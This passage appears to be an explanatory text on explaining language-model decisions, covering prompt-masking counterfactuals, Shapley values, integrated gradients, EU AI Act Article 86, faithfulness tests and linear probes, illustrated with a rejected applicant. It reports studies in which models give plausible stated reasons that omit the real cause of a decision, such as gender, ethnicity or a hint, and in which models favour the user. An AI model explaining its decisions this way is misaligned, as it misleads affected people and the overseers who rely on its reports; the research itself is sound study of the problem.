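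Toxic output is much rarer, so the second case study used 100 samples per version and a threshold of 5 percent. Across 1,000 prompts from a public collection, only 0.6 percent of OLMo's outputs were toxic, but a few prompts produced toxic text far more often. A sentence fragment about a "band of merry Trump-" led to toxic text in 27 of 100 runs with Llama and 3 of 100 with OLMo. The researchers also tested whether explanations could help people who deliberately look for harmful outputs. New prompts built around five random words from the explanations produced toxic text 3.0 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent when the words came from anywhere in the most toxic prompts. With 100 samples of each kind and widely varying results, chance could easily explain the difference.

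In the third case study, the models continued long story prompts, and the search masked sentences instead of words. Explanations averaged about two sentences, compared with about one word in the other studies. Paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations lowered the average negative sentiment of OLMo's stories from 0.39 to 0.28. But paraphrasing the same number of randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the reduction came from paraphrasing itself rather than from which sentences were chosen. The random choice included a sentence from the explanation in 31.6 percent of cases, which makes the comparison less clear. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the paraphrases, may also have made every sentence it rewrote more cheerful.

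Sometimes the search finds nothing. If a model leans to the right whatever the headline, no masking will bring the score below the threshold. Goethals and colleagues point out that this suggests the cause lies in the model and not in the wording of the prompt.

### Giving every word a score

The simplest way to score words is leave-one-out, which is also the first pass of PCE-1. Let *N* be the set of all words in the prompt and let *v* be the score of the output when only certain words are visible. The score of word *i* is the change that its removal causes:

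$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Changing one word at a time requires one altered prompt for each word. This method measures a word's importance while every other word stays in place, so it can miss words that duplicate one another's effects.

Suppose a prompt contains two insults, and the model's output is toxic with probability 0.9 if at least one insult is present and 0.1 if neither is. Removing either insult alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so both leave-one-out scores are 0, even though removing both insults would lower the probability to 0.1.

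Shapley values avoid this result. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the words to an empty prompt one at a time, in a random order, and recording how much the score changes as each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

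Here *n* is the number of words, *S* is a set of words added before word *i*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words are added before it. Each insult raises the probability by 0.8 in the half of the orders where it is added before the other insult, and adds nothing in the other half. Each insult's Shapley value is therefore 0.4, and the two values add up to 0.8, the full difference in probability between a prompt with the insults and one without them.

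With a threshold of 0.5, PCE-1 would first find that masking either insult alone fails, then that masking both works, so the counterfactual explanation is to mask both. This is more useful than the Shapley values to someone who wants to fix the prompt, as a second example shows. Suppose two words are harmless separately but offensive together, so the probability of toxic output is 0.9 if both are present and 0.1 otherwise.

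| Method | Either insult is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 for each | 0.8 for each |
| Shapley values | 0.4 for each | 0.4 for each |
| Counterfactual explanation | Mask both | Mask either one |

The two prompts have the same Shapley values, although changing the output takes two edits in the first and only one in the second. Shapley values average over every order in which the words can be added, so they don't show whether the words duplicate each other or work together.

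Calculating exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the prompt's words. A ten-word prompt has 1,024 subsets and a 30-word prompt has over a billion, so programs such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample. Many subsets leave out most of the words, and the method relies on the model's responses to these fragments being meaningful.

Integrated gradients take a different approach and require access to the model's weights. A gradient measures how quickly the score changes as a token's embedding, the list of numbers that the model starts from, changes slightly. Gradients at the actual prompt can fail in the same way as leave-one-out, because slightly weakening one insult does almost nothing while the other is at full strength. Integrated gradients therefore average the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the real prompt:

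$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i)^{\top} \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} F\bigl(e' + \alpha(e - e')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

In this formula, *e* stands for the prompt's embeddings, *e′* for the baseline's, and *F* for the score to explain. As α goes from 0 to 1, all the words move together from the baseline to their real values. Like Shapley values, the results add up to the difference in *F* between the baseline and the prompt. If the model treated the two insults alike, each would again get 0.4.

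The baseline has to represent the absence of a word, and different baselines give different scores. *F* must also change smoothly as the embeddings change. The share of sampled outputs that a classifier labels toxic doesn't meet this condition, because sampling a token has no gradient. Investigators usually explain the probability or raw score of particular output tokens instead.

### When the output is a whole text

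Goethals and colleagues let the model write new outputs after each edit. The alternative is to keep the original output and calculate how probable it would be under the edited prompt. The log-probability of a text *y* with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, given the prompt *x*, is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Measuring how much each edit changes the probability of the original output takes only one calculation per edit, but it doesn't show whether the decision would change. Masking a line of Claire's résumé might make the exact wording of her rejection much less probable but leave her just as likely to be rejected. The target should be the answer "no" if she wants to know why she was rejected, and the sentence about team management if she wants to know why the note mentions it.

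Keeping the output fixed causes another problem when the model reasons before it answers. The final answer may depend mostly on sentences the model has just written, and those stay in place when the investigator edits the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that most scoring methods therefore miss influence that passes through the generated sentences. Their method, CAGE, scores how strongly each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on the generated sentences before it. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. It then follows every path from the prompt to the answer, multiplies the scores along each path, and adds up the results.

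Suppose a screening model writes an assessment before it decides. The assessment depends on the applicant's work history (0.8) and the job description (0.2). The decision depends on the assessment (0.7) and directly on the job description (0.3). Counting only direct influence, the work history has no effect on the decision. Following the paths gives it 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, while the job description gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. If the matrix *A* holds all the direct scores, a single formula gives the total influence of every sentence on every later one:

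$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion weights. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences between the real sentences of school mathematics problems and measured what proportion of the real ones received a roughly equal share of the credit for the final answer. CAGE raised this proportion in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scoring method, and the average improvement across all 20 was 40 percent. With the simplest masking method on Llama 3 8B, the proportion rose from 0.26 to 0.44, so more than half of the real sentences still received too much or too little credit.

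That test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because it assumes the model uses the sentences a person would need. Another test removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. If the scores are faithful, the probability should fall quickly. CAGE did better than the corresponding direct method in all 80 main comparisons, usually by a modest amount.

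The scaling can also mislead, because a sentence that made a rejection less likely gets a score of zero, as if it had no effect. And because the influences always add up to 1, a sentence can get a large share of the influence even when the answer hardly depends on the prompt. CAGE's graph connects sentences, unlike a feature attribution graph, which passes through the model's internal features.

### Scores that favour certain positions and punctuation

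Different scoring methods often disagree about the same prompt, partly because each has its own biases. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, measured these biases using texts that contained nothing to explain. They trained two small classifiers, BERT and ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. Some sequences consisted only of full stops and commas. They applied six scoring methods and recorded which token received the highest score. Over many texts, an unbiased method should give each position the highest score about equally often.

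In practice, plain gradients on ModernBERT strongly favoured the beginning of the sequences of full stops and commas, scoring 0.66 on a scale from 0 (no preference for any position) to 1 (the maximum). Integrated gradients scored 0.16, but also somewhat favoured full stops over commas. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the outputs from many partly masked texts, scored 0.07.

The classifiers may have contributed to these patterns, since a network trained on random labels can develop accidental tendencies. But the six methods gave different patterns on the same networks, so some of the bias must come from the methods. In all six combinations of classifier and artificial dataset, the method with the most position bias also differed most from the others. This is a reason to suspect a method that disagrees with all the rest, although agreement doesn't prove that the others are right.

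Kamp and colleagues found weaker biases in real text. They trained the same classifiers to recognise statements about cause and effect, and tested them on groups of three sentences in every possible order. Without bias, the most important word would have appeared equally often in each position. For BERT, it appeared slightly more often in the last sentence. On ModernBERT, integrated gradients picked out causal verbs such as "changed", but also punctuation and words such as "the".

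These classifiers are much smaller than current language models and don't write text, so the size of the problem in chatbots is uncertain. Claire's name is at the top of her résumé, so a method that favours the beginning of a text could highlight her name even if it didn't affect the model's output. An investigator can check by moving the name to the end and recalculating the scores.

### Are masked prompts too strange?

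Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that prompts with words blanked out are unlike anything most models saw in training. A change in the output may therefore reflect how the model handles strange input more than what the missing word contributed. This could explain why masking "to" had such a large effect on OLMo's articles. The objection also applies to the tests of CAGE, in which Walker and Ewetz replaced sentences with end-of-text markers that normally appear only where a text stops.

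One response is to fill the gap with natural text. ReAGent, one of the scoring methods in the CAGE experiments, does this with words that another language model predicts. But a natural replacement may carry the same information as the original. If the program replaces "Claire" with "Emma", the name still suggests that the applicant is a woman.

Madsen and colleagues propose training the model on masked text from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring randomly hidden tokens, with the hidden share ranging from none to all. It therefore learns to treat the mask as a sign that no information is available at that position. In their evaluation, the model comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

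This works well for leave-one-out, where each word is either present or masked. It works less well for integrated gradients, which Madsen and colleagues use to score input words. Their training covers the word and the mask at either end of the path, but the blends in between aren't tokens, so they don't occur in the training text. Their four interpretability measures also concern the model's internal concepts and don't test whether its word scores are more accurate. The method can't be used on existing models that learned only to predict the next token. Even with a perfect mask, the two insults would still have leave-one-out scores of 0.

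### What a rejected applicant could learn

Suppose the employer runs a search on Claire's application and finds two explanations. Masking either her first name or her list of previous jobs would bring the chance of rejection below the threshold. The first explanation might give her grounds for a complaint, while the second tells her which part of her record counted against her. The employer could send her only the second, and it would be accurate. In the experiments by Goethals and colleagues, the average number of explanations per prompt ranged from 2.4 to the maximum of five. A fair report would include all the explanations found, because whoever chooses among them has considerable influence over how the decision is understood.

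Even with a complete list, the effect of masking "Claire" might come from the blank rather than the name, so the employer should also run a name-swap test. Claire can't tell from the explanation alone what to do next. Goethals and colleagues separate the question of what in the input caused an output from how to act on the answer. For example, hiding a career break from the model is different from not having had one. Claire could also ask the model what would have changed its answer, but someone would have to check the reply because it is generated text too.

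She can't run the search herself, so a legal right to an explanation matters. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives this right to people affected by a decision that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems used in employment, but the right doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

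Article 86 doesn't say how to produce the explanation. Goethals and colleagues assume that explaining the system's role includes explaining why it produced a particular output for that person. Under a narrower reading, an employer might only have to say that a language model screened the applications, and describe the criteria and the main reasons for the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation under the narrower reading would seldom do that, because it could leave out the effect of an applicant's name.

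The starting date is harder to establish. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it with effect from 27 July, as the National Law Review reports. For systems listed in Annex III, the amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties that follow, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the amendment doesn't postpone it directly, but the right depends on a classification whose rules don't yet apply.

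Another amended provision, Article 111(2), supports the later date. It covers high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the postponed rules begin. The Act applies to their operators only if the systems' designs change significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this would exempt a private employer's screening tool from Article 86 if it was in use before December 2027 and its design stayed much the same. The amended provisions on dates don't mention Article 86, so the Commission or the courts may have to settle the question.

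Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to refer mainly to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which covers significant decisions made solely by automated means. If nobody at the company reviewed the model's answer, Claire may already be entitled to an explanation under that law.

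## Testing a model's stated reasons against its behaviour

If the employer has to explain Claire's rejection, it could most easily send her the model's own note, which gives her lack of team management experience as the reason. If that explanation is right, adding team management to her résumé should raise her chance of a yes, and changing her first name should make no difference. The employer can check both. The note could have either or both of two faults that Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) define in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. An explanation is unsound if it cites something that had no effect on the answer, and incomplete if it omits something that did.

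*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's reasons, like its answers, can vary between runs, so each check takes many runs.

### Reasons that omit the cause

Much of the research on incomplete explanations starts from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). The study used questions from the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which describe two people and ask something that the description doesn't settle. In one, two women sit on a conference panel, one of them uses a wheelchair, and the model has to choose which woman knew her material. The description also mentions that one woman took notes and the other answered questions confidently, so the model can cite details other than the wheelchair. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the study as finding that the models' reasoning often justified stereotyped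 answers without mentioning the stereotype.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. The explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender. A reader who saw only one version of the question would be convinced by the reason given, such as the younger woman's problem-solving or the experience the older woman had gained with age.

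To measure this across many questions, Matton and colleagues compare two numbers for each piece of information in a prompt. The causal effect (CE) is how far the model's answers shift when that information changes. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is how often the explanations cite it as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two:

$$r = \text{corr}(\text{CE}, \text{EE})$$

A score near 1 means the explanations mostly cite the factors that affect the model's answers. In the nursing example, gender has a large CE and an EE of zero, which lowers the score.

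Newer models often write a long chain of thought before a short final answer, and one may mention an influence that the other omits. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a test in which prompts hinted at which answer to give. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, acknowledged the hint in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. A user who sees only the answer therefore gets a much less complete explanation. These figures also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Across all the models, one automatic judge rated 69.7 percent of the explanations faithful and another 82.6 percent.

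### Searching for biases that the reasons leave out

Most tests for bias vary attributes that researchers chose in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that choice in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They look for "unverbalized biases", which are attributes that consistently change a model's decisions but seldom appear in its reasoning. They use "bias" to mean a systematic effect, which may or may not be unfair.

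In the search, a language model first reads 30 of the task's inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes attributes that might influence a decision, without seeing any of the decisions. For each attribute, a model then writes two versions of many applications, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. Another model checks whether the edits change anything else. This check removed 42 percent of the proposed attributes. The model under test reasons about each version and answers yes or no.

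As in the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, only pairs with different answers count. Suppose that 1,000 applicants each appear with and without a statement of their religion. In 60 pairs the model approves only the version with the statement, and in 30 only the version without it. The gap is 3 percentage points. McNemar's test, here without the small correction that subtracts 1 from the difference, gives

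$$\chi^2 = \frac{(60-30)^2}{60+30} = 10$$

If religion had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur with a probability of about 0.0016. That would be convincing if religion were the only attribute tested, but a search that tests 40 attributes at the usual 5 percent level will produce two false alarms on average if none of them matters. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.00125, so the result for religion is not significant after correction.

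It fails narrowly, since a split of 61 to 29 would have passed. The same proportions in 2,000 pairs would have passed easily, with a statistic of 20. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole search at or below 5 percent, but it also causes the search to miss real effects. With samples of 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and a corrected threshold of about 0.001, Arcuschin and colleagues could reliably detect only gaps of at least 4 to 5 points.

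For every pair with different answers, the remaining check uses another model to judge whether either response cites the attribute as a reason. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count. If more than 30 percent of these pairs cite it (more than 27 of the 90 in the example), the pipeline drops the attribute, because the model's reasoning discloses it often enough. To save money, the pipeline tests attributes on small samples first and abandons those with little chance of reaching the threshold.

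### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues applied this to hiring, loan approval and university admissions, using seven models: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. Typical effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points, and the largest was 6. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. The racial gap was in the same direction in most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested. The search also found attributes that a tester might not have thought of. QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish for a job that didn't require it, and both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in formal language.

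In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its responses cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair, the two versions differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, yet the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

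The same model rejected a janitor with an income of $156,564 when his loan application described him as Caucasian and approved him when it described him as African American. The stated reasons for the rejection were an income "exceptionally high for a janitor" and possible fraud, while the stated reason for the approval was a strong income. Karvonen and Marks had already found similarly neutral-sounding reasons given for biased hiring decisions. One such pair could be due to chance, so the evidence is the 6-point gap across 1,490 pairs, with ethnicity cited in 1.7 percent of the flips.

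The pipeline has no paraphrase baseline. This matters less than it would for a flip rate, because random reactions to wording should mostly cancel out in McNemar's test, but an edit that consistently changes something besides the attribute would still distort the results. To test the pipeline on known biases, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or penalise certain attributes. The pipeline detected 85 percent of these biases, always in the right direction. When the instructions told the model to state the bias openly, the pipeline correctly excluded it every time.

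The published confidence intervals are wider than the significance tests imply. Only 67 percent of the reported biases have a 95 percent interval that excludes zero, although all of them passed a much stricter test. For religion, the *p*-value of about one in a million implies an interval of roughly 2 to 5 points, but the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7. The most likely reason is that the intervals were calculated as if the two versions were unrelated applications, which loses the precision that pairing provides.

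The 30 percent threshold also excludes an attribute cited in 31 percent of flips, although the reasoning omits it in the other 69 percent. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unverbalized biases, and none in admissions, partly because it mentions demographic details so often. It mentioned one attribute related to race in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. Of 30 attributes that the pipeline flagged in the other six models, 27 didn't count as unverbalized biases in Grok, 10 because its reasoning mentioned them and 17 because their effect on its decisions wasn't statistically significant. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted demographic details and called them irrelevant, which the pipeline counts as citing them. But if race does affect the decision, a reason that dismisses race is false, and arguably more misleading than one that omits it. Having few unverbalized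 biases is therefore weak evidence that Grok is fairer or more faithful than the other models.

### Whether biased answers come with biased reasoning

These omissions raise the question of whether reading a model's reasoning can reveal its bias. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models with 2 to 8 billion weights on BBQ. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged whether each chain of thought was biased. Biased reasoning and biased answers tended to occur together, but the correlation was below 0.6 for every model and every type of bias. It was at most 0.56 for age, nationality and social class.

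Their method probably understates the link, because they counted every wrong answer as biased, including ordinary mistakes, and the judge also made errors. Even so, a monitor that looked only for prejudiced statements would miss many wrong answers. The reasoning does influence the answer to some extent. The model's answers improved when the researchers inserted unbiased reasoning that the same model had written, and got worse when they inserted biased reasoning.

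Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, found that some models reasoned correctly but then chose a biased answer that conflicted with their reasoning. They gave five open models questions about gender for which the correct response was always that the answer could not be known. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of correct responses from 43 to 76 percent for Llama 3 8B on BBQ, but lowered it from 85 to 68 percent for QwQ on another set of questions.

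### A case for stated reasons

An explanation can omit something important and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next one. They showed other language models a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and asked them to predict the same model's answer for a similar patient. The predictors tried first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

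$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of errors in predicting a model's behaviour that the model's explanation removes. If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, so the NSG is 30 percent. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, NSG ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

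Some of this gain would come from any sensible explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. The 4.3-point difference, calculated before rounding, is evidence that a model's explanations contain information about its own decisions that another model's explanations don't, but most of the gain doesn't depend on that information.

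In 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation was so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one such case, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that when the numbers are equal it avoids taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

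That case suggests a hidden preference about gender, but it wasn't typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation were more likely than other changes to come with a misleading explanation, but changes in sex, race or age were not. The models seem to have been worse at describing how they weighed complicated evidence than at reporting social bias. However, explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, where values mattered most and the average NSG was only 6 percent.

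### Asking a model what would change its answer

Claire might also ask the model what would have got her an interview. Its reply would be a self-generated counterfactual explanation. To be a good one, the change it suggests has to make the model give the other answer when it sees the altered résumé in a new conversation. The change should also be small, because "ten years as a director" might well get her the interview but would tell her almost nothing about how close she had come.

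An earlier study, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), tested both qualities on tasks simple enough to map completely. In one, seven models predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could ask about every one and find the smallest change that flipped the prediction. The other two tasks concerned house prices and heart disease.

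| Measure | Asked for any change | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that worked, income task, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Changes that were exactly the smallest that worked, all tasks | 3% | 15% |
| Average overshoot when the change worked, OpenAI's o3 | 16–50% of the possible range | 1–2% |

Without further instructions, the models proposed changes so large that they were almost certain to flip the model's answer. When asked how a cheap house could be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 described the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46 percent of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually proposed one too small to flip their answer. No model did well at both flipping its answer and keeping the change small.

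Unstable answers don't explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91 percent of the model's unsuccessful changes failed under every wording. In the 30 DeepSeek-R1 70B chains of thought they read, the model compared the sizes of possible changes correctly but never tried to predict its own answer to the altered question. Telling it to make that prediction raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 percent.

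Larger models may do better on ordinary text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to reverse their own verdicts. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the edits stayed close to the original text. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because the study measured how much of the text an edit preserved, not whether a smaller edit would have been enough. Replacing "terrible" with "great", for example, preserves most of a review's text while greatly changing the opinion it expresses.

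When the models identified the key evidence before editing it, their explanations became more plausible, because the edits were smaller and matched the passages that people had marked as important. The explanations also became less faithful, because the edits reversed the verdict less often.

An investigator can still use a model's self-explanation to decide where to look. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' explanations were unstable and only weakly faithful, while methods that repeatedly alter the records and rerun the model were more reliable but took a lot of computation. Starting these methods from the details the model had cited gave results of similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation. The employer could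 do the same with Claire's note by first testing the lines about management instead of every pair of words in her résumé.

### Consulting a copy that hasn't seen the attribute

If the tests show that Claire's name lowered her chances, the obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore the name. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tried this on 65 yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and promotions. They compared each answer with the one the model gave when the prompt didn't mention race or gender. The table shows the average distance from that blind answer, measured in the log-odds of "yes".

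| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only the redacted version, shown later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. Some instructions reduced the average advantage of particular groups, so they would have looked successful in a test of group averages alone. Part of the extra distance may come from the added wording, which often made the models more willing to say yes to everyone.

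A language model, unlike a human recruiter, can check what it would have decided without the applicant's race and gender. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. A model could use it to get the copy's decision on a prompt with race and gender removed, which the researchers call self-blinding. When the researchers wrote the redacted prompts themselves, both models usually adopted the copy's answer. Their decisions were then closer to those made without race and gender than with any instruction alone, and no group had a significant advantage.

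The models used the tool much less effectively on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 24 percent of cases and Qwen in 30 percent. When told not to discriminate, they almost never consulted one. Under the "ignore" instruction, a third of GPT-4.1's redacted prompts and 78 percent of Qwen's still contained gendered pronouns. An employer would do better to have ordinary software remove the details and send the application to the model only once.

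Self-blinding removes only the influence of the redacted information. If Claire's name is redacted, the copy still receives the career breaks and descriptive wording that can put women at a disadvantage. Someone also has to know which attribute to remove, and removing it is sometimes wrong, as with the patient who might have an ectopic pregnancy.

The method records what the copy saw and answered, which shows when the model overrules it. In a second experiment, the models judged disputes between the user and another person, and the copy wasn't told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when it favoured the user and 76 percent when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased towards the user. That may be too strong, because the model still had the original prompt when it gave its final answer, and whatever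 biased its first judgement could have biased this one too.

Luo and colleagues propose a related method that doesn't require anyone to name the attribute in advance. The model answers and explains itself, a second model deletes everything from the prompt that the explanation didn't credit, and the first model answers again in a new conversation. On BBQ questions, this reduced the number of influential but uncredited details from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which credited different details from one run to the next, showed no such reduction. The method also relies on the first explanation to mention everything relevant, so if Claire's note mentions only management, her degree is deleted along with her name.

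Both methods produce a new decision without explaining the old one. If the second answer is yes, Claire gets her interview, but the employer still doesn't know whether her name or the model's random sampling caused the first rejection.

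## Probing: what can be read from a model's internal states

Swapping the names on Claire's and Thomas's résumés can show that the name affected the answer, but not how. The model might have represented Claire as a woman and scored her lower because of it. Or it might have responded to the name itself, perhaps because "Claire" appears less often than "Thomas" in its training text about project work. If the model has open weights, an investigator can check whether its activations encode the applicant's gender.

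The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute of a text from the model's activations. Alain and Bengio introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a neural network contributes. They found categories became easier to separate with each deeper layer.

### Building a probe for gender

The investigator starts with a set of résumés, half of them with women's names, and runs each one through the model. At one chosen layer, she saves the activations for the last token or averages them over all the tokens. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, this gives a list *h* of 3,072 numbers for each résumé. She labels the women's résumés 1 and the men's 0, and fits a weight for each number, together with an offset *b*:

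$$P(\text{woman} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The term $w^{\top}h$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. Logistic regression fits *w* and *b* so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, without changing the language model.

She then tests the probe on résumés she did not use to fit it, to see whether it has found a real pattern. This test is needed because, with 3,072 weights and only a few hundred résumés, some choice of weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

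Researchers usually report the result as an AUC (area under the curve, sometimes written AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen woman's résumé gets a higher score than a randomly chosen man's. If two women's résumés score 2.1 and 0.4 and two men's score 0.9 and −1.3, the probe ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

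Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B using requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. Half the requests had features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?". Every request included an instruction to sign off with a man's or a woman's name. At the best layer, the probes identified the writing style with 98.8 percent accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7 percent.

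### The difference between two averages

A simpler method needs no fitting. The investigator averages the activations for the women's résumés, does the same for the men's, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{women}} - \mu_{\text{men}}$$

The result is a difference-in-means direction. A résumé's score is $\theta^{\top}h$, which shows how far its activations extend in that direction.

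Logistic regression can give a different direction, because the weights that best predict an attribute don't always show how the model represents it. Suppose the activations consisted of two equally variable numbers. Women average two points higher than men on the first, and the groups have the same average on the second. Within each group, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.8. The second number can therefore be used to predict part of the random variation in the first, so the best linear classifier subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first. Someone who took these weights to show how the model represents gender would wrongly include the second number. The difference in means is (2, 0), which leaves it out.

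*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared the methods on Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using simple true and false statements. The difference in means was about as accurate as logistic regression, and adding it to the activations had more effect on the models' answers. *MURANO* (2026) reports a reproduction on the 13-billion-weight model in which the effects on answers were within 0.03 of the original values, but the probes' accuracies differed by up to 10.5 percentage points.

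Either method can pick up something that only correlates with the intended attribute. In the 13-billion-weight model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was nearly perpendicular to the one for the same statements with "not" added. Marks and Tegmark suggest that such directions may partly reflect how closely two words are associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. A statement linking closely associated words tends to be true, and adding "not" makes it false. Similarly, a probe trained only on sentences with "he" and "she" might detect pronouns and fail on first names.

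### Encoding gender, associating it with competence, and using it

A model needs information about gender to refer to Claire as "she" in a letter, so showing that it encodes gender is not enough to show that it is unfairly biased.

| Claim about the screening model | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It encodes the applicant's gender | A probe predicts gender from the activations for new résumés |
| It associates gender with competence | A separate measure of competence in the activations differs between otherwise identical male and female résumés |
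| It uses gender in its decision | The decision changes when someone alters the gender information in the activations |

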